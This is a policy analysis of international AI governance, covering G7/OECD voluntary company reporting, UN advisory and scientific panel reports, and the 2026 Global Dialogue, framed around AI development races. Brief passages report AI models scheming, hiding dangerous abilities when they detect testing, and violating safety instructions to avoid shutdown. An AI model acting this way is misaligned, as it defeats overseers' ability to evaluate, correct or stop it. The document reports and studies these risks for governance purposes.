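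*How are AI developers managing risks?* (OECD, 2025), published in September 2025, analysed the first 20 submissions. Its summary described increasingly sophisticated ways of evaluating and reducing risks, including adversarial testing, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and AI tools that help developers understand a model's behaviour. But the evidence consisted of the companies' own accounts of what they do. *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?* (Hersey, 2025) noted that the answers varied widely, partly because the form had so little structure. It also noted that companies emphasised European Union legislation as an influence on their governance of AI, which suggests that binding law was already shaping what they reported voluntarily. The OECD's next analysis will draw on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

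Bogen and colleagues read 24 first-round reports and drew on interviews and 110 survey responses. They found the reports hard to compare. Thirteen organisations described company-wide practices, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one wrote mainly about specific models. Few gave error rates or test scores, and most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they planned. The reports also varied in length. OpenAI's was 30 pages, Google's 28 and Anthropic's 10, according to Brookings' *HAIP Report Annex* (2026). Bogen and colleagues suggest that the companies under the most scrutiny, which could give the most detailed answers, may instead point readers to documents they have already published and control.

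### What a rival could learn from OpenAI's answers

OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), published on 15 April, is a useful test because it is among the fuller ones. On whether a system is fit to leave development, it describes red-teaming (adversarial testing) by people and automated tools. Before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI worked with more than 100 outside testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had access to versions of the model for several months. The report also names organisations that tested OpenAI's models independently. METR examined how well o1 could act autonomously and do AI research, and Apollo Research tested it for scheming, meaning the covert pursuit of goals its developers did not intend.

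A rival learns something from this, because METR and Apollo could contradict OpenAI if it invented an account of their work, which makes doing so risky. In another answer, OpenAI sets out a rule from its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needs them before OpenAI develops it further.

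The rival learns much less about current practice. GPT-4o was 11 months old when OpenAI published its report, and the company released its next major models, o3 and o4-mini, the following day. OpenAI did not indicate how long anyone had tested those. It wrote that it may retrain a model or add safeguards in response to tests, and that it sets priorities by "impact, feasibility, and alignment with risk thresholds". It gave no example of a postponed launch, so the rival cannot tell whether OpenAI would delay a release because of a test result.

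The information most useful to a rival was in OpenAI's revised Preparedness Framework, published the same day as the report. Under the framework, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, but it would first acknowledge the change publicly. OpenAI's caution therefore depends partly on that of its competitors, as in a trust dilemma.

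In the earlier trust-dilemma example, a developer would be careful only if it was more than two-thirds sure that its rival was careful too. Suppose the developer initially puts that probability at one half. A careful rival would certainly give a particular answer, and a racing rival would give the same answer with probability r. By Bayes' rule, reading the answer raises the developer's estimate to 1/(1 + r), which exceeds two thirds only if r is below one half. The answer can therefore change the developer's decision only if a careful company is more than twice as likely as a racing one to give it.

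Much of what companies report falls short of this. Almost any frontier developer can truthfully write that it uses red teams, whether they work for six months or six days, so r is close to 1 and the reader's estimate barely changes. Stricter checks for false statements would not help, because this statement is true of almost every developer. A dated record of the tests on each model, confirmed by the outside testers, would be much harder for a racing company to produce.

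Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) itself gives rivals even less information. Its answer to the same question about testing is one sentence that refers readers to the Transparency Hub on the company's website, and most of its other answers are similar. The Hub may be informative, but Anthropic can edit it, so a rival would have to keep copies to know what the company had claimed at the time. Anthropic does make one claim that is easy to check, which is that with every new model it publishes a model card or system card (a document on what the model can do and how the company tested it) or an addendum to an earlier one.

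The value of such promises depends on what happens when a company breaks them. In April 2025, Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025) reported that a Google model had no model card and that the card for OpenAI's Deep Research had appeared weeks after the product's release. Both lapses were detected quickly and the companies faced criticism, but the pledges carried no penalty. Nine days after the Fortune article, the OECD published Google's first report under the framework.

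The reports also arrive slowly. OpenAI's second one appeared almost 18 months after its first, partly because the OECD was revising the questionnaire until May 2026. The length of task that AI systems can complete would have doubled four to six times in that period, at the doubling times that METR and the UK AI Security Institute have estimated. The OECD lists Anthropic's second report under the second quarter of 2026 but gives its publication date as 2 October, so competitors apparently waited at least three months to read it. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint can depend on quick detection, and an annual description of company policy is far too slow to provide it.

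### The 2026 revision and the Évian summit

In 2026 the OECD revised the reporting framework, but the code of conduct did not change. Version 2.0 of the framework, launched on 28 May, separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems) so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. It also has a more structured format and takes account of AI agents. The OECD mainly wanted the changes to attract small and medium-sized companies.

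The new structure should make frontier developers easier to compare, which addresses one of the main complaints about the first round. The answers are no easier to verify, because the OECD still leaves companies responsible for their accuracy. More reports from small firms also do not reduce the pressure on the few companies that are racing.

G7 digital ministers met in Paris at the same time. Their declaration commended the revision, according to *Results of the G7 Digital and Technology Ministerial Meeting* (2026), published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications. The G7 text also records the ministers' plans for talks on making AI risk assessment frameworks easier to compare. The talks would include the OECD and members of an international network of public bodies that evaluate advanced AI. Such work could eventually matter more than the new questionnaire, because test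 results are comparable only if the testers measured the same thing.

The leaders took the matter no further when they met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June. The French hosts invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral AI and Salesforce, which Tanner and colleagues call unprecedented. Over a working lunch, leaders and executives discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure. The leaders adopted nine declarations. One, on protecting children online, included commitments on age-appropriate chatbots and AI-generated child sexual abuse material. Their other AI discussions centred on supply chains, infrastructure and sharing information about incidents.

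Their texts did not mention the Hiroshima Process, and Tanner and colleagues report no agreement on the pace of frontier development. Incident sharing is the measure most closely connected to racing. Learning of one company's accident could persuade the others that haste is dangerous, provided that companies disclosed accidents they would rather hide. Meta and Mistral did meet with heads of government at Évian, but more than five months later Mistral had still not kept its reporting pledge, and Meta had made none.

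### The argument over voluntary reporting

Speed is one point in favour of a voluntary scheme. The G7 produced its code about five months after the Hiroshima summit, and the first company reports appeared within two years of the summit. Legislation can take longer to take effect. In 2026, the European Union postponed the AI Act's obligations for high-risk systems by 16 months. The G7 scheme also attracted several leading American developers without an act of Congress, and it requires little from governments that disagree about regulation.

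Reporting may also improve companies internally. Bogen and colleagues found that it can help an organisation clarify who is responsible for what, find gaps and bring scattered policies together. This probably helps companies with immature procedures most. At a frontier developer that already has a safety team and a written policy, the obstacle to caution is more likely to be what the company would lose by falling behind its competitors.

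However, companies decide whether to report and how much to reveal, and those with the most to hide have the least reason to take part. Even participants may resist a stricter format. Bogen and colleagues report that University of Tokyo researchers interviewed 11 of them and heard objections to a proposed system for scoring or ranking reports. Fewer than half of the 17 organisations on the task force that helped develop the framework submitted a report.

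Some laws also require companies to produce this kind of document. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is designed to meet the baseline requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, which overlaps with what OpenAI tells the OECD, but a regulator can act on a breach of the legal requirements. The OECD report therefore adds little restraint for a developer covered by such laws, though it may still be the only common format for companies in countries without them.

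The present scheme could be strengthened without a new law. Bogen and colleagues propose that companies disclose which parts of their reports independent auditors have checked, who the auditors were and what they found. They also suggest that governments favour companies with meaningful reports. Audits would make false answers more likely to be detected, and favouring these companies in public contracts would make care more profitable. Governments could do this through their own purchasing rules, without waiting for the G7 to agree. It would most influence developers that want to sell to those governments, and would have no influence on a Chinese developer that the OECD's eligibility rules exclude.

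## The UN advisory body's report and the Global Digital Compact

China and most developing countries did not help write the OECD and G7 standards. Every government has a seat at the UN, so a UN agreement could in principle cover both sides of a race between states. In October 2023, Secretary-General António Guterres asked a group of experts how the world should govern AI. In September 2024, governments adopted a weaker version of the group's advice in the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology.

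### The advisory body and its mandate

Guterres launched the High-level Advisory Body on AI on 26 October 2023. It had 39 members from 33 countries, chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity, so they could not commit their governments or employers to anything.

The co-chairs were Carme Artigas, then Spain's state secretary for AI, and James Manyika, a senior executive at Google. Other members included Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer; Natasha Crampton of Microsoft; and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. The United Nations' *Secretary-General's Advisory Body Members* (2023) also lists the United Arab Emirates' minister for AI and Anna Abramova, who directed an AI centre at a Moscow university. Two Chinese academics,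 Zeng Yi and Zhang Linghan, also took part. Few other forums had brought together people from so many rival companies and states.

From the start, Guterres focused on harms that were already apparent. He said that, "without entering into a host of doomsday scenarios", it was clear that malicious use of AI could damage public trust and democracy (United Nations, *UN Secretary-General launches AI Advisory Body on risks, opportunities, and international governance*, 2023).

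The body's terms of reference, which appear in the United Nations' *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), nevertheless raised the possibility of a powerful new institution. The body was to report on the options by the end of 2023, and its second report might recommend the functions, form and timetable of an international AI agency. It also had to respect existing UN structures and the prerogatives of states and industry. An agency with power to inspect companies would have been hard to fit within those limits.

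The interim report of December 2023 set out five principles, including that AI governance should serve the public interest and rest on the UN Charter and human rights law. It also ranked seven governance functions by how much authority they would need, from watching for new developments, which would need the least, to setting norms and holding states to them, which would need the most.

The members then received more than 250 written submissions and held a series of "deep dives" with over 500 experts. An annex lists three sessions on peace and security but none on AGI or loss of control. According to the feedback, monitoring and enforcement would first require a treaty, and nobody had yet made the case for them. Some respondents disagreed and wanted a new body with "muscle and teeth".

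The final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024. The advisory body's members described it as a majority consensus, and none of them had to endorse every point. It does not name dissenters, so readers cannot use it to compare Tallinn's view of an agency with those of the company executives.

### Seven recommendations

The body's main complaint was that most countries had no say. It examined seven initiatives outside the UN, including the OECD principles and the Hiroshima Process. The G7 countries had joined all seven, while 118 countries had joined none. The United Nations report offered seven remedies:

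- An international scientific panel would publish a yearly report on AI's capabilities, opportunities, risks and uncertainties. It would also issue quarterly research digests and extra reports when new risks emerged. The body suggested starting with 30 to 50 experts.
- A policy dialogue would bring governments, companies and civil society together twice a year to compare their rules. States could also report serious AI incidents there if they wished.
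- A standards exchange would keep a register of definitions and technical standards, debate their quality and identify gaps. The main international standards organisations had adopted 117 AI standards by mid-2024, but had no agreed definition of terms such as "safety".
- A capacity development network would link training centres that offer officials, researchers and entrepreneurs expertise, data and computing power.
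- A global fund would help countries that could not otherwise afford computing, data and testing tools. The body estimated the need at $350 million to $1 billion a year, including contributions in kind.
- A global AI data framework would set common definitions and standards for the origin and use of training data. It could rely on model contracts instead of binding law.
- An AI office in the UN Secretariat would support the other initiatives and advise the Secretary-General.

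None of these measures would penalise a developer or state for racing. The panel could change beliefs about the danger, and the dialogue could give rivals a little information about each other. The body also hoped that cooperation through the fund would reduce geopolitical competition. The fund seems unlikely to have much effect on that competition, because the countries that most need it are not those racing to build the most powerful models.

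The standards exchange might have mattered more in the long run, because inspectors need an agreed standard for judging systems. The members noted that formal safety standards could one day support monitoring and verification by an agency.

### Races, weapons and superintelligence

The members argued that AI governance must be global to avert both "AI arms races" and "races to the bottom" on safety and rights. They warned that without a framework that included everyone, "competitive dynamics" might tempt governments and companies to cut corners.

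The argument for universal membership is stronger for races to the bottom than for arms races, because any country outside an agreement could attract developers with laxer rules. An arms race involves a few powerful states, and adding 118 countries to an agreement would do little to reassure the United States about China. Universal membership could still make an agreement between those two countries more legitimate and harder to evade.

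The report's strongest passages on military AI are in a box on security. The members warned of new arms races, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of AI to armed groups. They said AI should not make decisions to kill, and urged states to finish negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons by 2026. They also wanted states to develop common ways to test and verify military systems. But none of the report's seven recommendations dealt with weapons, and the members wanted the proposed AI office to focus on civilian uses.

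AGI received even less attention. The United Nations report does not include the term in its list of abbreviations and refers instead to "superintelligence", which the advisory body's members thought no AI system of 2024 had. They had consulted people who expected AI to bring abundance and others who feared extinction, and said they did not know which future was more likely. They chose to focus on near-term risks and opportunities.

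### What the surveyed experts feared

In May 2024 the office of the Secretary-General's technology envoy surveyed 348 AI experts from 68 countries on the body's behalf. It asked how concerned they were that various harms would become substantially more serious or widespread within 18 months. These are some of the results:

| Harm | Concerned or very concerned |
|---|---|
| Damage to information, such as disinformation | 78% |
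| Use of AI by states in armed conflict | 75% |
| Inequality from unequal control of AI | 74% |
| Malicious use by criminals, terrorists and other non-state actors | 72% |
| Discrimination, especially against marginalised groups | 67% |
| Harm to workers | 52% |
| Unintended autonomous actions, including loss of human control | 42% |
| Unintended interactions among AI systems | 38% |

The experts were least concerned about the two harms closest to the usual fears about AGI, although 74 per cent expected technical change to accelerate and 89 per cent expected adoption to accelerate. These answers fit the body's near-term agenda, but the survey covered the period before November 2025. An expert could dismiss a loss of control in that period and still consider it the greatest danger of the following decade. The respondents came largely from the UN's own networks, and they rated how concerned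 they were about each harm rather than how likely it was.

Opinion also varied by region. On a scale from 1 to 5, experts from the UN's Western group, which includes the United States and Australia, rated unintended autonomous actions 2.95 on average, while experts from elsewhere rated them 3.28. Worry about losing control of AI was therefore not limited to Western experts in this sample. For state use of AI in armed conflict, the averages were 4.45 in Africa, 4.43 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 4.03 in the Western group.

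Women were more concerned than men about every harm on the list. Experience of building AI made less difference. Experts who reported it rated their overall concern at 3.95 on average, compared with 4.00 for the others. The regional differences give some support to the body's case for wider representation, since a forum of rich countries might give too little weight to military AI.

### Three institutional models

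The advisory body's members looked to older institutions for lessons but cautioned that none fitted AI exactly. Three of their examples correspond roughly to shared science, joint development and inspection.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research so that governments can negotiate from a common body of evidence. The advisory body's members believed it had made it easier for governments to cooperate and had helped steer climate negotiations towards concrete policies. The AI panel they proposed would work faster than the IPCC, which takes several years to complete each full assessment.

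The AI panel would also give governments a smaller role than the IPCC does. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, which is slow and can weaken the wording but makes it harder for them to disown the findings later. The AI panel's experts would reach their conclusions independently. Their report, like the OECD's expert papers, might therefore convince a government of the danger without assuring it that its rival agreed.

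CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, pools its members' money, talent and equipment. A joint laboratory could in theory end an AI race if the leading states built their most advanced systems there and nowhere else. The body suggested a more modest "distributed CERN" that would link computing centres in different regions and give more researchers access to them. It thought AI required a less centralised approach than experimental physics. Such a network would spread the benefits of AI, but the leading companies could keep racing outside it.

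The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the usual model for an AI inspectorate. The agency helps states use nuclear energy peacefully in return for guarantees that they will not use it to make weapons. According to the United Nations report, 182 states have comprehensive safeguards agreements, which let the agency check their nuclear material through inspections and monitoring. The Security Council can act against a state that breaks its obligations.

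The members thought this would be difficult to copy. Nuclear technology depends on specific materials, and states control much of the supply. AI is a loose collection of techniques with countless uses, and companies hold many of the most powerful systems. The members also expected weaponised AI to be inexpensive to build and easy to hide, unlike nuclear weapons.

A footnote in the same report weakens that last objection. The members observed that any given AI system becomes cheaper over time, but the most advanced systems, "arguably the most important to control", were becoming more expensive. An inspectorate could therefore concentrate on the few organisations that can afford frontier training, whose large data centres are hard to hide. This would not stop others from using or copying older models, and a developer might find a way to train a dangerous system with less computing power. But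 the nuclear analogy fits a limit on frontier training better than it fits control of all military AI.

Another precedent, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), does not rely on nuclear-style inspectors. It sets safety standards that states enforce by restricting access to their markets. An aircraft from New York can land in Geneva without a new safety audit because both countries apply the same standards. States could similarly require AI developers to meet shared standards before entering their markets. The members noted, however, that civil aviation is easy to separate from military aviation, while general-purpose AI has both civil and military uses.

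The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to combat money laundering, is not based on a treaty. Its members review one another, and countries or companies that ignore its standards damage their reputations. Companies submit reports under the G7's Hiroshima scheme, but the scheme has no comparable review.

### Why the body did not recommend an agency

The members stopped short of recommending an agency mainly because the case for one with powers of reporting, monitoring, verification and enforcement "has not been made thus far", and because governments had shown little interest in an expensive new organisation. The members also wanted proposals that the UN could realistically carry out within a year.

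They left the option open. If the risks became "more serious, and more concentrated", governments might need an institution with those powers. The United Nations report gives three possible thresholds for starting to create one:

- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain;
- the deployment of systems that nobody can trace to a responsible person, company or state;
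- signs that AI systems have qualities suggesting the emergence of superintelligence.

The agency could then develop safety standards, monitor systems that threaten international peace, investigate incidents and verify that states met their obligations. The members also thought that enforceable red lines might eventually require a global mechanism. They cited restrictions on human cloning as an example of a limit that AI research might one day need.

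These thresholds are reasonable but vague. The members did not define a test for any of them or say who would judge whether AI had crossed one. The first is especially open to dispute, since some scientists already saw a prospect of uncontrollable AI in 2024. A government whose companies were leading the race would have an incentive to deny that AI had crossed it. Under the body's plan, member states would decide whether to begin, and the scientific panel could commission research on the question in the meantime.

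Timing is also a problem. The members cited the gradual development of chemical weapons law as a precedent. That process took 94 years, from the first of the Hague Conventions of 1899 and 1907 to the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. But they also warned that, because AI is fast, autonomous and opaque, waiting for a threat to emerge could make any response too late. If they were right, governments should begin work on verification before anyone crosses a threshold, even if they delay creating the agency.

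### What governments kept in the Compact

The General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact without a vote on 22 September 2024, as an annex to a broader agreement called the Pact for the Future. The advisory body had published its final report only three days earlier. Diplomats had negotiated the Compact over several months while the body was working, and drew on its interim report and its emerging ideas. The OECD, in its online catalogue of AI policies, notes that several of the final recommendations found a place in the Compact, but governments treated them very differently:

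| Recommendation | What governments agreed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | To establish an independent panel within the UN | Kept, with the details left for later |
| Policy dialogue | To start a global dialogue alongside existing UN meetings | Kept, but not necessarily twice a year |
| Standards exchange | To call on standards organisations to work together | Weakened, with no new exchange |
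| Capacity network | To support training through partnerships and existing UN mechanisms | Weakened, with no dedicated network |
| Global fund | To ask the Secretary-General for voluntary financing options | Weakened, with no fund or money |
| AI data framework | To set up a UN working group on data governance | Replaced by broader talks |
| AI office | To ask for a proposal to build on the technology envoy's office | Replaced by an office for all digital technology |

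Governments therefore kept the two proposals for studying and discussing AI, the panel and the dialogue, but were more reluctant to accept those that involved money or new administrative structures. The Compact also omits some features proposed for the panel and dialogue: quarterly digests, special reports on emerging risks and a place to share information about AI incidents. Of these, incident sharing was the most likely to restrain an AI race.

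The Assembly still had to negotiate how the panel and dialogue would work, and did not create them until 2025. The technology envoy's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies in January 2025. It coordinates work on AI but also covers the rest of the UN's digital agenda.

The Compact does not legally bind states. Its section on AI covers civilian matters such as scientific assessment, standards and help for developing countries. Governments dealt with military AI in a separate part of the Pact for the Future, where they agreed to keep assessing its risks. The Compact sets no limit on training frontier models and provides for no inspections. A government could meet all the Compact's commitments on AI and still urge its companies to build AGI as fast as possible.

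Russia proposed a late amendment to the wider Pact that opposed UN interference in matters of domestic jurisdiction. The Assembly voted not to consider it, then adopted the Pact and its annexes without a further vote. Governments plan to review the Compact during the Assembly session that begins in September 2027.

### The hardest risk and the limits of consensus

The advisory body can be criticized for avoiding the hardest risk. Its terms of reference invited it to describe a new agency in detail, and its members included both builders of frontier AI and people who feared it. Yet they spent far more of their report on participation, data and development than on how to stop a dangerous system. They acknowledged the possibility of extinction but declined to judge how likely it was, and they left the decision on an agency to governments, even though rivalry between those governments might cause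 the danger.

Their defence is that nothing stronger would have won consensus. The fate of the seven recommendations supports this, since governments that would not commit to a modest fund or a register of standards would hardly have accepted inspectors in their data centres. A demand for an agency might also have alarmed them into rejecting the panel. The panel would at least give them a trusted source of evidence if the danger grew.

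This defence suits the Compact better than the report. Diplomats needed a text that almost every government could accept, but the experts served in a personal capacity and did not need anyone's consent. They could have recommended the same seven measures and also defined a measurable threshold for an agency, or asked the panel to study how inspectors might verify a limit on training. Neither step would have required governments to create anything expensive.

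The members' more substantive reason for caution was that they did not believe the evidence in 2024 justified an agency, and they had mostly heard the same in their consultations. An inspectorate created too early might have measured the wrong things or helped the leading companies keep out competitors. Whether that caution was wise depends largely on how much warning governments would get before AI escaped human control, which the body did not try to estimate. In 2025, by contrast, an expert panel convened by former presidents of the General Assembly called for work on a UN agency for AGI.

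## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance

In the Global Digital Compact, governments promised a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI but left the details for later. They agreed the details in August 2025, and both bodies began work the next year. The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, and governments discussed it in Geneva the following week. Neither body can fine a developer or inspect a data centre, so they could slow a race only by changing what competitors believe about the danger or know about each other.

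### What resolution 79/325 created

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (resolution 79/325, 2025) established an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. Its 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They review existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, without doing experiments of their own, and produce one summary report a year, plus shorter briefs on particular themes when they see a need. The report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so the members can describe a danger and assess possible responses but cannot tell governments which to adopt.

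The Secretary-General runs an open call for candidates and proposes a list, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation, and UN staff cannot serve. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and must keep doing so once appointed. The panel elects two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country.

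The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternately in Geneva and New York. The Assembly listed seven subjects for discussion, including safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights and open-source models. Competition between developers and the pace of development are not on the list. But the list is illustrative, and the co-chairs of each meeting choose its main topics, so they could add either topic.

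Both bodies must keep to the non-military domain. A June 2025 draft of the UN General Assembly resolution used that phrase only to describe the Compact, in its opening paragraph, but the final resolution applies it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. This puts an arms race outside their remit, although the line is hard to draw for a general-purpose model. The panel may assess how much a model could help criminals break into a power grid, but not how much it could help an army do the same.

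The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation* summarises the speeches. Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, said the group had been flexible in the negotiations but still regarded capacity-building and meaningful participation as core priorities. Denmark, for the European Union, stressed the panel's scientific independence. The United States did not force a vote on the AI resolution, though it did so that day on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics.

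### The vote on the 40 members

The United States objected six months later, when the Assembly came to appoint the members in February 2026. It asked for a recorded vote and argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate, according to Particle.news' *UN General Assembly Appoints 40-Member Scientific Panel on AI After Recorded Vote*. The Assembly approved the appointments by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted the call for a vote.

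American allies in Europe and Asia disagreed with the United States and voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to the Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*. Ukraine abstained over a narrower concern about the Russian nominee's ties to state institutions, according to Particle.news.

The panel could in principle meet Ukraine's concern by showing that no member's employer influenced its findings. The American objection is harder to answer. The United States objected before the panel had published anything, and its objection was about whether the UN should be doing this work, so a more careful report would not resolve it.

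The panel's members come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The American and Chinese members do not represent their governments, but the panel is one of the few standing bodies in which scientists from both countries have to agree on a text about the risks of AI.

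### Capability, control and safeguards

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) published its *Preliminary Report* less than five months after its members took office. They describe it as a broad consensus that no member had to endorse in full. The first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

The panel found that progress in AI capabilities had not slowed and might be accelerating. The top score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for general-purpose models, rose from 8 to 45 per cent in 16 months. The top score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 per cent in January 2025 to 88 per cent in 2026. The length of certain software tasks that leading systems could complete had been doubling every four to seven months.

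The panel also explained why such scores can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers during training, which makes it look more capable than it is. Many tests have become too easy to distinguish between very capable models. Some models can recognise that they are being tested and might then hide a dangerous ability, which would make them look less capable than they are. The panel did not estimate whether memorisation or hidden abilities distort scores more.

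The figures also age quickly. They cover FrontierMath problems only up to the third of four difficulty tiers. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on the fourth, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* If task lengths keep doubling at the rates the panel reports, they will grow by a factor of 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the first Dialogue and the second.

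The panel's wording on loss of control is stronger than anything in the UN advisory body's 2024 report. It found that reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems are lacking, and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In the laboratory, systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. The panel expects the risk to grow significantly as developers give systems more freedom to act.

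The panel also described how the problem could worsen by itself. AI developers reportedly use AI to write 75 per cent of their new code, and some forecasters expect this to speed up further advances. On RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research engineering, AI agents outperformed human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks. The panel regards these results as a lower bound on current ability, because models have improved since.

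There is stronger evidence that nobody can yet guarantee that AI systems will obey than there is about how likely a disaster is. Violations in a laboratory show that a system can disobey, but not how often it would do so in ordinary use or whether operators could recover. The panel gave no probability for a catastrophic loss of control.

On safeguards, the panel found that companies largely design the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mostly see the test data companies choose to share. It concluded that without independent testing like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". Leading developers had begun to restrict models that crossed their own risk thresholds, but no outsider sets or checks those thresholds.

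The panel's main example is Anthropic's Mythos model. In testing, it found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let a remote attacker crash a machine. Anthropic limited access to selected organisations so they could fix their software first. A developer in a race can therefore hold back a product, at least for a time. But Anthropic did so by its own choice, and a rival with a similar model could release it widely.

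Restraint of this kind would not work for a model whose weights anyone can download. The panel rates the developer's ability to limit misuse of such a model as "almost none", since users can retrain it and the developer cannot recall it. The panel also lists the benefits of open models for poorer countries, which can adapt them to local needs and keep sensitive data at home.

### Who has the computing power

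The panel's most quoted figures are national shares of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. In 2025, the United States had 75 per cent, China had 15 per cent and all other countries together had 10 per cent. Because the figures cover only known clusters, a government or company that concealed a large data centre would appear to have less computing power than it did. The shares are also based on where the machines are, not on who uses them.

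The contest looks closer by other figures in the report. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35 and everyone else 13. The United States had five times as much of this computing power as China but produced fewer than twice as many notable models. The count does not measure the models' quality, so it cannot show how far behind the best Chinese model was.

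The difference matters because, in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a wide lead gives the frontrunner more reason to pause than a narrow one. An American official might conclude from computing power that there is time to be careful, but might not conclude this from the number of models.

Companies produced 91 per cent of the notable models. A few firms also dominate the supply of advanced chips. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, ASML (lithography machines), TSMC (chip manufacturing) and Nvidia (chip design) are single suppliers that each hold 80 per cent or more of their markets. The panel treats this concentration mainly as a problem of economic and political power. The concentration could also help inspectors, because most of the hardware for a very large training run has to come through a handful of companies.

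### One sentence on racing

The panel addresses racing directly in only one sentence of its report. In the security chapter, it states that rapid, coordinated action on shared standards could reduce risks by avoiding a "race to the bottom" caused by pure competition between corporations and countries.

The sentence covers competition between companies and between countries, and it proposes a remedy. But it cites no research, and none of the findings listed beneath it are about competition. The panel did not examine whether rivalry has shortened safety tests or whether standards have restrained a race in any other industry. Neither question appears in its list of gaps in the evidence or among the subjects it suggests for future briefs, which include the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments. The panel is similarly brief on AGI, which it mentions in a sentence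 about how the meaning of "AI" has shifted over time.

Ressa came closer to the subject when the report appeared. In the announcement from the United Nations (2026), she said that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", but she did not name those forces.

The bar on prescribing policy does not explain the omission. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change works under almost the same rule and still assesses ways to cut emissions. The AI panel wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and called a UN platform for talks among frontier developers, governments and scientists a promising option. It could also review research on how competition affects testing, or on how one state could check another's promise to slow down, without breaking the rule. In its report, "verification" means checking that an AI system works as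 intended, not checking whether a rival has kept a promise.

A lack of data may be a better explanation. The panel can only synthesise existing studies, and developers rarely publish how long they tested a model or whether a competitor's launch hurried them. The OECD's questionnaire for companies does not cover either point, so researchers would have to collect that evidence before the panel could assess it.

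### The first Global Dialogue in Geneva

The Dialogue opened on 6 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries attended, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* also reports more than 3,000 participants and over 60 ministers. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of more than 170 countries and 4,200 participants. By either count, far more governments attended than belong to the G7 or the OECD.

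The agenda had four themes: AI's opportunities and implications; the divide between countries; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and oversight. Organisers received over 1,500 written submissions in the six months beforehand. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first.

That difference reflects the UN's membership. Most member states are developing countries that do not build frontier models and want the computing power, skills and money to use AI. In its *SC Statement to 1st Global Dialogue on AI Governance, July 2026* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, asked for financing and measurable progress on existing commitments. These priorities are compatible with concern for safety, because a ministry that cannot test a model has to rely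 on the developer's account of it. At one Geneva session, reported by eTrade for all, Urvashi Aneja of the Digital Futures Lab in India described the lack of capacity to oversee AI as one of the least-discussed divides.

The United States took part at working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, spoke about adoption, economic growth and uses of AI that preserve liberty. Roberto Viola of the European Commission called for a credible and independent scientific baseline and warned against a race to the bottom. Washington's emphasis on faster adoption gives rivals no assurance that American companies will wait, although it does not by itself require developers to skip tests.

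China had voted for the panel and, with the Group of 77, had backed a bigger role for developing countries. At the AI for Good summit in Geneva, held the same week as the meeting, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state research institute, launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating foundation models. Common tests would make it easier for rivals to compare safety results, but would not reveal whether a developer had another model that it had not submitted.

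Secretary-General António Guterres opened the Dialogue by calling for a global system of AI governance. He also proposed an AI child safety pledge, guaranteed access for developing countries, and renewable power for all AI data centres by 2030. None of these would affect how fast companies develop frontier models, except that a shortage of renewable power might delay some data centres.

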